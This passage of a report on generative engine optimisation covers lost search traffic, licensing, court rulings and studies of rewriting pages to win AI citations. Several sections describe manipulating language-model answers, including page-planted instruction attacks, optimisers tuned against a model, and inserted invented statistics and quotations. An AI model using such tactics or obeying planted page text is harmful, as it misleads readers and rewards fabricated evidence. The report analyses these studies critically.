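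The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the loss across all searches. Google had an overview for about 42 per cent of them, and people made about 0.63 clicks on each of the others:

without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search

with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search

That is a fall of about 16 per cent for American desktop users in early 2026, and it will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

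Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the German and French versions of the same articles, separately for each language. They chose these languages because Google made AI overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. Between the months before May 2024 and the rest of that year, average traffic fell by 15.7 per cent for the English articles and by 10.8 per cent for the German ones. English traffic therefore fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to German (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945), and it fell by 4.8 per cent relative to French. The loss amounts to roughly 100 million visits a month.

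Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss was among American readers, their visits from search dropped by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the experiment's estimate of 16 per cent. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the two studies cover different years and Wikipedia is unlike most sites. The comparison also assumes that English traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend as German and French traffic, and Agarwal and Sen point out that some other event in 2024 could have affected only one of the languages.

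### Publishers' own figures, and Google's reply

Publishers have reported much larger losses. Business Insider's traffic from search fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 per cent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024. MailOnline reported a 56 per cent drop in its click-through rate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes a survey of larger American publishers in which the median fall in visits from Google was only 10 per cent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported declines as gains.

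These figures include the effects of everything that happened to a site, not just AI Overviews, and the publishers with the worst losses are the most likely to talk about them. Business Insider's decline began two years before AI Overviews existed and spans the ranking updates of 2023. German Wikipedia lost more than a tenth of its search traffic without any overviews. Aleyda Solis, an SEO consultant, suspects that text advertisements and other boxes on the results page may have taken more clicks than AI Overviews in some product categories. The research firm SparkToro estimated that up to 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click on an outside site, but Pew had found a share of about two-thirds a year earlier, when fewer than a fifth of searches produced an AI summary.

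The decline in click rates may also have paused. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 2.43 billion appearances by 53 brands in Google's results. Click rates levelled off in the first two months of 2026, although the agency had predicted that they would keep falling that year.

Google maintains that overviews help publishers by making search more useful and sending people to good pages through the links. *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (askstudies, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling investors in July 2025 that overviews were driving over 10 per cent more queries of the types that show them. Even if he is right, the extra searches do not make up for the lost clicks. With 10 per cent more searches and 38 per cent fewer clicks on each, websites would get 1.10 × 0.62 = 0.68 of their former clicks from such searches, a loss of 32 per cent.

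Google has also argued that the remaining visits are worth more. Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. People with overviews also did not search more often or rate their searches as easier or better. The two-week study may have been too short to detect a slow change in how much people search, but it was long enough to show that better visits did not make up for the lost clicks.

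Some sites gain from AI answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which activity in Reddit communities rose after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit had few clicks to lose because it seldom ranks at the top of ordinary search results, and it stood to gain a more prominent position because it is one of the sources that overviews cite most. Other publishers hope for the same result when they pay for GEO.

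### A newspaper and a luggage maker

The effect on income depends on what the publisher sells. Suppose a newspaper gets a million visits a month from Google. The average visitor looks at two pages, which earn $10 per thousand views in advertising, or 2 cents per visit. One visitor in 10,000 takes out a subscription worth $100, which adds another cent, so a visit is worth 3 cents. A travel-bag maker gets only 10,000 visits a month, but 2 per cent of visitors buy a bag, at a profit of $40 each, so a visit is worth 80 cents. Both then lose 16 per cent of their visits.

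| Per month | Newspaper | Luggage maker |
|---|---|---|
| Income from search visits before | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Loss when visits fall by 16% | $4,800 | $1,280 |
| Value of being named in AI answers | about $0 | $1,600 |
| Income after | $25,200 | $8,320 |

The $1,600 figure is based on the assumption that AI answers name the bag to 200,000 shoppers and that one in 5,000 of them buys it as a result. That makes 40 extra sales, against 32 lost through the fall in visits. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the luggage maker loses money. It can't easily measure the rate, because a customer who read the name in an answer may buy the bag in a shop three weeks later.

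Better optimisation offers the newspaper little. At Pew's rate of one click on a cited source per hundred overviews, it would have to get every such click from 16 million overviews a month to replace its 160,000 lost visits. A licensing fee of $4,800 a month would replace the income from those visits.

### Why publishers find it hard to refuse

A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler and lose only its place in ChatGPT. The choice has been much worse with Google, which took material for AI Overviews from the same index as its ordinary results. Google's separate control, Google-Extended, covers the training of AI models but not the overviews. The newspaper in the example could have avoided a loss of $4,800 by leaving Google entirely, but it would have given up $25,200 a month.

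In February 2026 Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news partnerships in Europe, told publishers that letting them opt out of AI Overviews without affecting search was a "huge engineering project" (Tobitt, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, 2026). On 3 June the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to do it. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. The same month Google began testing the opt-out switch in Search Console, starting with selected site owners, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. Google told the CMA that controls for individual pages were feasible but would take the full nine months allowed, until about March 2027. According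 to PPC Land, Google also said that it could not feasibly remove content from models already trained on it.

Opting out may achieve little. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the overview from a rival's article and still place it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper also loses its citation, though this loss is small because citations in overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. If every newspaper withdrew, Google might have no good answer to show and people would go back to the links, but no newspaper can bring that about alone. Publishers also worry that a site missing from overviews will fall in the ordinary rankings over time.

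Newspapers have more reason to opt out than luggage makers do, so opt-outs could add to the shift towards publishers with something to sell. Agarwal and Sen warn that answers may get worse if many good publishers withdraw.

Blocking may also become common without each site owner choosing it. Cloudflare planned to block AI crawlers by default on its customers' pages with advertising from 15 September 2026. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, expected this to remove up to 30 per cent of the world's top sites from AI Overviews. That upper limit would apply only if the block covers the crawler Google uses for overviews and site owners leave the default in place.

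### Licences and payment per crawl

Licensing has so far gone mainly to large organisations. By July 2025 OpenAI had deals with Hearst, Condé Nast, Vox Media, The Atlantic and News Corp, and Perplexity had several of its own, according to Dataconomy (2025). Google followed in December 2025 with a paid pilot for newspapers including The Guardian and The Washington Post. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes audio briefings and AI-written article summaries on the newspapers' own Google News pages. The Financial Times joined in February 2026. By October 2026 Google was reportedly paying roughly 100 publishers, out of the more than 3,000 publications, platforms and other content providers it has commercial partnerships with. It has also told news publishers to share content for AI training or lose their existing fees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News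 Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*.

A licence replaces lost advertising income but does not bring in subscribers, email addresses or regular readers. Vox Media had a deal with OpenAI but still began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blaming the "decimation of search traffic". Small publishers have little to bargain with, and large ones may come to depend on Google for fees as they once did for visits.

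Publishers' incentive to practise GEO also depends on how they are paid. A newspaper that receives a flat annual fee earns nothing more from an extra citation, but one whose fee rises with each citation has the same reason as a content farm to write for the model.

Under pay-per-crawl, a site's server quotes an AI crawler a price before sending the page. If AI companies fetched the example newspaper's pages a million times a month, a price of about half a cent per fetch would recover its $4,800. The ADM+S Centre reports that the idea has not caught on. One likely reason is that a crawler can usually find the same facts for free on another site, sometimes in an article copied from the original. Exclusive reporting and large archives have a better chance of earning money this way than a page on the weather in Portland.

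### The court cases and the regulators

American publishers have tried using competition law against Google, and in 2026 they lost twice before Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington. Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google broke the law to protect its search monopoly. On 20 March 2026 he dismissed a case by two smaller newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) gives two of his grounds, that the companies did not take part in the market they said Google had restrained and that they had sued too late.

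They had also accused Google of tying, which means forcing a customer who wants one product to take another as well. Mehta thought the arrangement looked more like selling a product only to buyers who supply a different one in return. He also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews were not separate products, according to Press Gazette.

The second ruling came on 30 September, in cases brought by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg. They argued that Google made publishers supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, and it resembles what Mehta had described in March. But reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and he found none. Publishers only expected visits in return for their pages, he wrote, and "an expectation is not an agreement". Schwartz (2026) writes in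 *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* that there were no negotiated terms, commitments, or messages showing that both sides had agreed to anything.

Publishers thus lost the case because the old exchange was informal. Their other claims also failed. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, Media Innovation, 2026) explains that the claim of attempted monopolisation failed because the plaintiffs had not clearly defined the market, and that the court did not hear the claims under state law. Mehta wrote that he did not take the alleged harms lightly. But according to *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (PYMNTS, 2026), he thought antitrust law could not substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology.

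These rulings do not decide whether AI answers infringe copyright. Agarwal and Sen note that copyright law has long considered whether a new use replaces the original in the market, so evidence on lost clicks may matter more in copyright cases.

Regulators in Europe can act without proof of a bargain between Google and each publisher. The CMA could act because it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets it impose rules in advance. The European Commission announced an antitrust investigation in December 2025, a month after opening a separate case about Google's spam policy. So far, the CMA's order is the only result of these proceedings that publishers can use.

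### Cheap pages and who pays for them

A publisher can also respond by spending less on each page, since expensive articles are the first to lose money when visits fall. At 3 cents a visit, a reporter's $600 article needs 20,000 visits to break even, one of Demand Media's $15 articles would need 500, and a generated page that costs 12 cents needs four.

Machine-written articles became common well before most publishers had heard of GEO. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported on a study in which the SEO firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 pages from a large web archive. The share of AI-written articles climbed steeply after ChatGPT's launch, briefly passed the human-written share in November 2024, and then stayed about level with it until the data ended in May 2025. The result depends on the detector, and an AI-written article can still be useful.

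Flynn and Fischer (2026), in the Axios article *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report more recent figures on "AI slop", low-quality machine-written pages that exist to carry advertisements. Requests for advertisements from these pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The number of such sites in the second quarter was more than five times that of a year earlier, and traffic to them had quadrupled.

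The data come from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising and checks where advertisers' money goes. A page sends an advertising request when it has a space to fill. One visit can produce several requests, and not every request leads to a paid advertisement, so 834 million requests could mean a lot of money or a little. The count includes only pages that DoubleVerify recognises as slop, so it would rise if the company's detection improved. DoubleVerify also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advertisers a tool called AI SlopStopper.

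The headline links the increase to GEO, but Axios did not measure the connection, and the evidence about such sites mostly suggests other causes. DoubleVerify's researchers exposed one network of more than 200 sites, which they named AutoBait, after its operators left their AI prompts visible in the sites' code. Mathur (2026), in *Inside ‘AutoBait’*, describes a system that mass-produces clickbait articles and images for lifestyle sites that look independent of one another. Another group of networks, with over two million visits a month in early 2026, bought its traffic through advertisements showing AI-generated women, so it did not need citations from ChatGPT. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports DoubleVerify's estimate that one such network might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

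AI answers also send few visitors to the sites they cite, and a site funded by advertising needs visitors. If each page view produces five requests, the additional 650 million requests in September represent 130 million page views. If readers click a cited source once per hundred AI Overviews, slop sites would have needed every such click from 13 billion overviews that month to account for those views. Other AI search engines would contribute some visits, and a page written for AI answers may also rank in ordinary search, but GEO probably explains only a small part of the increase.

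Cheap generation and willing advertisers explain more of slop's growth than citations by AI search engines do. In July 2026 an advertising industry report found that slop was passing the quality checks advertisers rely on, and that some advertisers were paying more to appear beside it than they would on legitimate sites, according to TAG's *AdWeek* (2026). As long as that continues, slop can be profitable whether or not AI search engines cite it.

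### Whether AI visibility is worth buying

Agencies and software companies now sell GEO as audits, rewritten pages, placements on other sites and tools that track how often AI answers name a brand. There is no reliable figure for the size of this market. Vendors often sell GEO in the same contract as ordinary SEO, so any total depends mainly on which sales one counts as GEO.

The spread of llms.txt files suggests that demand for GEO has run ahead of evidence that it works. An llms.txt file describes a site's contents in a form meant for language models. Digiday reports that among three million websites, the number with such a file grew from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026. But the SEO software company Ahrefs examined server logs and found that 97 per cent of these files received no requests in May. Google says its AI features do not need them.

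Some of the trade's best-known consultants think GEO is overrated. Marie Haynes has called it a distraction, and in October 2026 SparkToro founder Rand Fishkin drew attention to her article and two others that questioned its value. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Is AI Search a case of The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, replies that anyone who judges GEO by clicks will be disappointed, and that companies should treat it as brand marketing and avoid short-term tricks that could bring a Google penalty. Haynes says requests for help with such penalties have risen from almost none to several a week, mostly from established businesses that had published thin or mass-produced pages.

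The evidence that GEO works as brand marketing is weaker than the evidence that it is a poor source of clicks. The Japanese aggregator TechFeed repeats a finding that people visit brands recommended by AI two to four times as often as competing brands. But AI search engines tend to recommend brands that are already popular, so the same pattern would appear even if recommendations had no effect. To separate the effect of GEO from that of existing popularity, a company would have to randomly vary its GEO spending across products or regions and compare sales.

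The number of answers that new web content can influence is also limited. According to TechFeed, only 6.8 per cent of ChatGPT's answers cite web sources, although that is more than five times the share a year earlier. Companies can now also advertise in ChatGPT. Advertisements appeared in 14 per cent of American conversations in May 2026 and in 26 per cent in June. Users click on only about one in 200 of them, but advertisers know what they paid for and how many people clicked. Even a successful GEO campaign does not provide this information, and its main attraction is that the recommendation does not look like an advertisement.

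## Rewriting a page so that AI answers cite it

The bag maker's simplest option is to change the words on its own page. Researchers usually test whether this works by giving a language model a question and a fixed set of pages, recording the answer, rewriting one of the pages and asking again. That page is in the set both times, so the experiment measures only the last factor in Martinez's formula, the chance that an engine cites a page it has already retrieved.

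### The first experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues assembled GEO-bench, a collection of 10,000 questions, and ran their main tests on 1,000 of them. The questions include real searches from Google and Bing, essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and some that GPT-4 wrote. For each question, they took the text of the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. They picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it using each of nine methods separately. Three of the methods add supporting material: quotations, statistics or references to sources. Five change the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words, and the ninth is keyword stuffing.

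Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, is the share of the answer that rests on a page, with less weight for later sentences because fewer people read them. For a page *c* it is

score(c) = Σ [words in s × e^(−position of s / n)] ÷ total words in the answer

where the sum covers every sentence *s* that cites the page, and *n* is the number of sentences in the answer. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. A final step scales the scores so that those of all cited pages add up to 100 per cent.

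Suppose an answer about travel bags has three sentences. The first has 20 words and cites a magazine. The second has 10 words, the third has 20, and both cite the bag maker. The weights for the three positions are 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368, so

magazine: 20 × 0.717 ÷ 50 = 0.287

bag maker: (10 × 0.513 + 20 × 0.368) ÷ 50 = 0.250

After scaling, the magazine has 53 per cent and the bag maker 47 per cent. A plain word count would have given the bag maker 60 per cent. Counting the first sentence as position 0 instead of 1 would change the raw scores but not the scaled ones.

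Before any rewriting, the chosen page scored 19.3 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected for one of five pages. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2 per cent, statistics to 25.2, more fluent prose to 24.7 and references to 24.6. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7. The gain of "up to 40 per cent" that GEO vendors quote is the rise from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent, a ratio of 1.41. The page went from about a fifth of the answer to just over a quarter, which does not mean 40 per cent more citations or visitors. In a smaller test on Perplexity, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1 per cent, a gain of 21 per cent.

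Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added references, the share of the answer drawn from Google's fifth-ranked page rose by 115 per cent on average, while the top page's share fell by 30 per cent. They saw this as good news for small publishers, who cannot compete with large companies for links. But the fifth page could still have a smaller share than the top page. If the top page started with 30 per cent of the answer and the fifth with 8, they would end with about 21 and 17. The experiment also covers only pages that Google already ranks in its top five, which many small publishers never reach.

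### C-SEO Bench

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *C-SEO Bench*. They used two tasks with three domains each. In the recommendation task, a model reads roughly ten product descriptions and recommends the best five. The products are retail goods from Amazon, video games from Steam and books from Google Books. In the question-answering task, the model answers from web pages, news articles or passages on both sides of a debate. The two tasks together contain 1,921 queries and more than 16,000 documents.

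They measured citation rank. If the model cites a page fourth before the rewrite and second afterwards, the page has gained two places. They tested most of the earlier methods and two of their own. Of their own methods, "content improvement" combines the others in a single rewrite, and "LLM guidance" puts a summary for language models at the top of the page, an idea borrowed from llms.txt files.

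With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only 3 of 54 tests showed a statistically significant gain. (The paper counts nine methods in six domains, although its results list ten.) LLM guidance raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and content improvement raised retail products by 0.18. No method significantly helped with question answering. Adding statistics lowered pages by an average of 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates, one of the areas where Aggarwal and colleagues had found statistics most useful. Even the method with the largest gain was risky for an individual seller, because LLM guidance moved 26 per cent of retail products up and 13 per cent down, and left 61 per cent where they were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method helped significantly, and every rewriting method lowered the average rank of retail products.

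Puerto and colleagues then moved the page to the top of the model's input without changing its text. This gained 2.77 places for retail products, almost eight times as much as the best rewrite. The gain was smallest for news, at 0.70 places. They conclude that traditional SEO matters far more than rewriting for the model.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because being first in the input only stands in for SEO. The researchers could simply move a page to the top, whereas a publisher has to outrank its competitors and may fail. The 2.77 places are the gain if SEO succeeds, while the 0.36 places are the average gain from a rewrite any seller can do in minutes. An AI search engine may also reorder pages before passing them to its model. The test does show that these models favour whatever comes first in their input.

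### Why the two studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures. A rewrite can lead a model to write more about a page without citing it earlier. If the third sentence of the travel-bag answer grew from 20 words to 40, the bag maker's share of the words would rise from 60 to 71 per cent, but the answer would still cite the magazine first.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Adjusting for position made little difference to the earlier gains. With added quotations, the score was 27.8 per cent without the adjustment and 27.2 per cent with it, both far above the 19.3 per cent for the original page. These figures don't support the other suggestion by Puerto and colleagues, that the earlier gains generally shrink once position is taken into account and so agree with the results Puerto and colleagues found.

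The choice of model matters too. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applied the nine methods to the same collection of questions, with the same measure but a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Quotations raised a page's share by 19 per cent instead of 41, and statistics by 2 per cent instead of 31. The candidate pages also came from a different web collection, so the model may not account for the whole drop.

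All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current ones. The researchers published web pages for 80 invented brands, with six versions of each brand's product: the original and five rewrites by different methods. The versions had identical specifications and almost identical prices. They then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok the six links and asked for a ranking. The most successful method, CORE, adds text to a page and keeps revising it until a model ranks the page higher. Its version came first for 66 to 76 per cent of brands, where chance would give 17 per cent, and the runner-up was at least 56 percentage points behind.

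Rewriting can therefore have a large effect on current engines, at least when an optimiser can repeatedly test its text against a model. But CORE had used some of ChatGPT's rankings as feedback, and the engines had almost nothing except the wording to choose by, whereas real travel bags also differ in weight and price. The result also did not carry over to every model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the same texts directly, it usually ranked CORE's version last. Link order mattered too. With ChatGPT, CORE's version came first for 74 per cent of brands in one order and 94 per cent in the reverse order.

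### When competitors rewrite too

A method that helps one page may help less once its competitors use it. Puerto and colleagues tested this by varying the share of competing pages that used the same method. When only one of ten retail products used LLM guidance, it gained about a third of a place. As more of the ten adopted it, the average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero. The gain from content improvement started lower and followed the same pattern, and results for video games were similar.

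That curve has to end at zero because it measures changes in rank. If all ten pages are rewritten, they still share the same ten places, so one page can rise only if another falls. The average change would be zero even if the rewriting had made every page much better.

Publishers still have as much reason to rewrite when the average gain falls. Suppose ten pages compete, and each rewritten page gains 0.04 places from every page that has not been rewritten, which loses the same amount. If only one page is rewritten, it gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places. If five are, each gains 0.20 and each of the others loses 0.20. If nine are, each gains only 0.04, while the last page loses 0.36 and can recover all of it by being rewritten too. In this simple model, rewriting a page always leaves it 0.36 places higher than it would otherwise be, however many competitors have already been rewritten. Every publisher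 therefore ends up paying for rewrites, but the average page stays where it started.

### Learning what a model prefers

Rules such as "add statistics" are guesses about what makes a model cite a page. Wu and colleagues built a system, AutoGEO, that derives the rules from the model's behaviour. For each of thousands of questions, it takes the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most and has a language model explain why one got the larger share. It then condenses the explanations into a list of rules and rewrites pages to follow them.

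Most of the rules could come from a style guide for human writers. They include stating the main conclusion first, covering the whole subject, explaining causes, giving specific data and avoiding promotional language. For shopping questions, the system learned rules that call for model numbers, technical specifications, and pros and cons. Two of the three engines also favoured text readable without a login or payment, which a newspaper with a paywall cannot offer without losing income. The rules for different engines overlapped by about 80 per cent on the same research questions. Rules for shopping overlapped with those for other subjects by only 35 to 40 per cent.

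AutoGEO raised a page's position-adjusted share from 20.2 to 43.8 per cent when a Gemini model wrote the answers to research questions. The best of the nine older methods reached 27.8 per cent, and two attacks that planted instructions in the page reached about 31 per cent. AutoGEO's gain was smaller with a Claude model, from 20.2 to 30.5 per cent.

A rewrite that doubles one page's share could make the answer worse by crowding out other sources, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether the answers stayed useful. With Gemini, the share of a reference answer's key points that appeared in the AI answer rose slightly, from 40.3 to 42.4 per cent, as did scores for clarity and insight. Results for the other models were mostly stable. The main exception was the Claude model's citation precision (how often a cited page supports the claim beside it), which fell from 96.5 to 85.0 per cent on the research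 questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that AutoGEO preserves the usefulness of answers, but this drop affects the links readers need to check them.

These tests also do not establish whether the rewritten source is correct. They mainly compare an answer with its sources, so if a page contains an invented figure and the model repeats it and cites the page, the citation counts as precise.

Other teams found smaller gains when they tested AutoGEO. *AgenticGEO* (2026), which used a Qwen model, reports a score of 23.7 for AutoGEO and 20.7 for keyword stuffing. Researchers usually report that their new method beats the previous one, so the most reliable figures for any method tend to come from later papers that use it as a comparison.

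Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, took automation further. Their benchmark, CC-GSEO-Bench, pairs more than 1,000 articles with over 5,000 questions, because publishers want an article to do well on many questions. It scores an article's influence in six ways, from the prominence of its citation to how far it dominates the answer. One AI agent looks for weaknesses in the article, another edits it and a third scores the result. The score for dominance rose from 4.9 to 8.8, with little or no improvement after the first five rounds. But a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, edited the articles, wrote the answers and judged them, so the improvement may be specific to that model.

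### Finding out why a page is not cited

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, collected 949 pairs of pages in which a model had cited one page but not the other for the same question. They then used a language model to diagnose why the other page was not cited. In 65.5 per cent of cases, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question. For example, a question about American tax deadlines might bring up a page about British ones. In 23.6 per cent, the system could not read the page properly, often because the text was loaded by a script or buried among menus. Poor presentation explained only 5.4 per cent. The remaining 5.5 per cent had causes outside the page, such as a preference for a better-known source.

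If these proportions are roughly right, most rewriting methods address the wrong problem. More fluent prose cannot help a page that lacks the answer or that the engine cannot read. Tian and colleagues therefore built AgentGEO, which diagnoses a page, makes a specific repair, checks whether the model now cites the page, and tries again if it doesn't. They tuned each page on 20 questions and tested it on 40 others. The citation rate rose from 56.6 to 79.5 per cent, although the system changed only about 5 per cent of the text. AutoGEO reached 68.8 per cent with much heavier rewriting, and on five of ten topics it did worse than leaving the page alone.

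Their study also shows little agreement about the older methods. The table compares results from four studies. The first two columns give the change in a page's share of the answer, the third gives places gained on web questions, and the fourth gives the change in the citation rate in percentage points.

| Method | Aggarwal and colleagues (GPT-3.5) | Wu and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | Puerto and colleagues (GPT-4o mini) | Tian and colleagues (GPT-4.1 mini) |
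|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +19% | 0.00 | +2 |
| Add statistics | +31% | +2% | −0.53 | +4 |
| Add references | +27% | +10% | +0.03 | +4 |
| More fluent prose | +28% | +22% | +0.03 | +4 |
| Simpler language | +14% | +8% | +0.02 | +15 |
| Keyword stuffing | −8% | −7% | not tested | +6 |

No method was best in every study. Simplifying the language ranked in the middle in the first study but was easily the best method in the last, where even keyword stuffing helped. A consultant who promises a fixed gain from adding quotations is relying on one model and one way of measuring that gain.

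Tian and colleagues also ran a version with retrieval, in which a standard word-matching formula first had to select the page as one of ten results from a pool of 50 competing pages. The repairs raised the chance of retrieval from 51.7 to 67.4 per cent, and the chance of a citation after retrieval from 85.2 to 89.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from retrieval, probably because a page that contains the missing information also contains more of the words in the question. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) likewise found that retrieval explained much more of the variation in citations on live engines than the properties of a page did.

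The same team tested AgentGEO on ChatGPT by putting original and repaired pages at public addresses and telling it to fetch them. The citation rate rose from 39 to 48 per cent, but with 160 questions the increase could be partly luck. For some pages, no repair worked. The system added fuller descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page on its machine learning course, but for "best online machine learning courses" the model still cited Coursera, a large course platform. Tian and colleagues suspect that Coursera's reputation was the reason.

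The effect of rewriting also depends on how well the page is already written. In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) had a model write advertising pages and then applied the nine older methods and AutoGEO. All ten made the pages less visible. On pages written by people, the same methods raised a page's share of the answer by about one percentage point on average. Liu and Xu argue that AI-written text is already fluent, so further edits only add repetition and make it less natural. If so, simple rewriting will lose value as more publishers draft with AI.

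Their own system, FeatGEO, has a model write a page to match a set of 13 features, such as the number of headings, lists, statistics and quotations, rather than editing a finished page. It searches for the combination of features that does best. With GPT-4o mini, this raised a page's share of the answer from 13.3 to 18.3 per cent. More visible versions often scored lower on quality, as judged by a language model. For one question about education, the most visible version had 23.7 per cent of the answer and a quality score of 87.8, while the version with the highest quality scored 92.7 but had only 8.4 per cent of the answer. The more visible version used more quotations and a more authoritative tone.

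### Better pages and the look of authority

*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a study of GEO in elections, separates rewrites that reorganise a page without changing its facts from those that insert evidence and those that change its style. Reorganising a page usually helps readers too. Moving a bag's weight from behind a menu to the first paragraph makes it as much easier for a shopper to find as for a model. Adding missing information also helps readers, if it is true.

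Inserted evidence is more of a problem. A waterproof rating from a real laboratory test improves the bag maker's page. In many of the experiments, however, a language model adds the evidence with little information beyond the original page. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten product descriptions against the specifications. Their checker flagged unsupported or contradictory figures in all 80 descriptions with added statistics, but in only 6 of the 320 descriptions from the other four methods.

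Some researchers include made-up evidence in their methods. Chen and colleagues write that, in the older methods, the quotations may be artificial, the sources invented and the statistics hypothetical. Liu and Xu's instructions for advertising pages ask for "impressive statistics tied to the brand" and "authentic-sounding quotes". A model also makes up the brand, so there are no real customers to quote. In the original GEO experiment, a page's visibility rose by 65.5 per cent after one of the showcase rewrites added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", without a source, to an article about robots and work.

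The finding that statistics or quotations attract citations therefore partly reflects how well supported the text looks. These experiments do not show whether real evidence attracts more citations than invented evidence. If it does not, honest publishers are at a disadvantage, because they have to pay for laboratory tests while others can invent ratings for free.

There are signs that people are also making pages look authoritative outside experiments. *GEO-Flag* (2026) used a detector to find web pages probably optimised for AI answers, and estimated that more than 65 per cent of the links those pages cite as sources have low verifiability. The estimate depends on the detector, and a claim with a weak source may still be true.

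Search engines could catch keyword stuffing by counting words and looking for hidden text. Invented quotations are harder to detect because they read well to both people and models, and publishers have no reason to hide them. For *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) rewrote each page twice with equally strong optimisation. One version keeps the facts, and the other adds a false claim backed by made-up authorities and citations. Both are fluent and well organised, so an engine can reliably tell them apart only by checking the claim itself, which takes far more work than counting words.

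## What decides citations in live AI search engines

On a live engine, unlike in most of the rewriting experiments, a search first has to find the page. Chen and Koudas studied the whole process by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions every day for 90 days, from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They asked 651 questions about home internet in the United States, a market dominated by a few large companies, and 55 about software that helps architects, engineers and builders write proposals, a market of small, little-known vendors. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations across the two markets.

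Conclusions from these data have several limits. Chen and Koudas used small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, through developers' programming interfaces (APIs), which may not behave like the consumer apps. The questions come from a monitoring platform that they run for client organisations, so they are not a sample of what people ask. Perplexity cited nothing in 96 per cent of its answers, so the results mainly concern ChatGPT and Gemini.

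### Comparing pages within one website

GEO consultants often advise publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to their pages. Pages with an FAQ block had 18.1 per cent more citations than pages without one, but the block may not be the cause. Large providers may be more likely to add FAQ blocks, and engines may cite their pages for other reasons.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a large provider and a small blog have 100 pages each:

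| | Pages with FAQ | Citations per page | Pages without FAQ | Citations per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider | 80 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Small blog | 20 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| Both sites | 100 | 8.4 | 100 | 4.6 |

On each site, pages with an FAQ block average one citation fewer than the others (10 against 11 on the first site, 2 against 3 on the second). But across both sites they average 83 per cent more (8.4 against 4.6), because 80 of the 100 FAQ pages are on the first site, which engines cite more, compared with 20 of the 100 other pages. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

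Chen and Koudas avoided the trap by comparing each page only with other pages of the same website. Their model is

log₂(1 + citations) = website's own level + Σ (β × page feature) + remainder

where each β measures how citations vary with one feature once the website's general level is out of the way. A β of 0.19, for example, means about 14 per cent more citations, since 2 to the power of 0.19 is 1.14. The apparent benefits of the usual advice then disappeared:

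| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within websites |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
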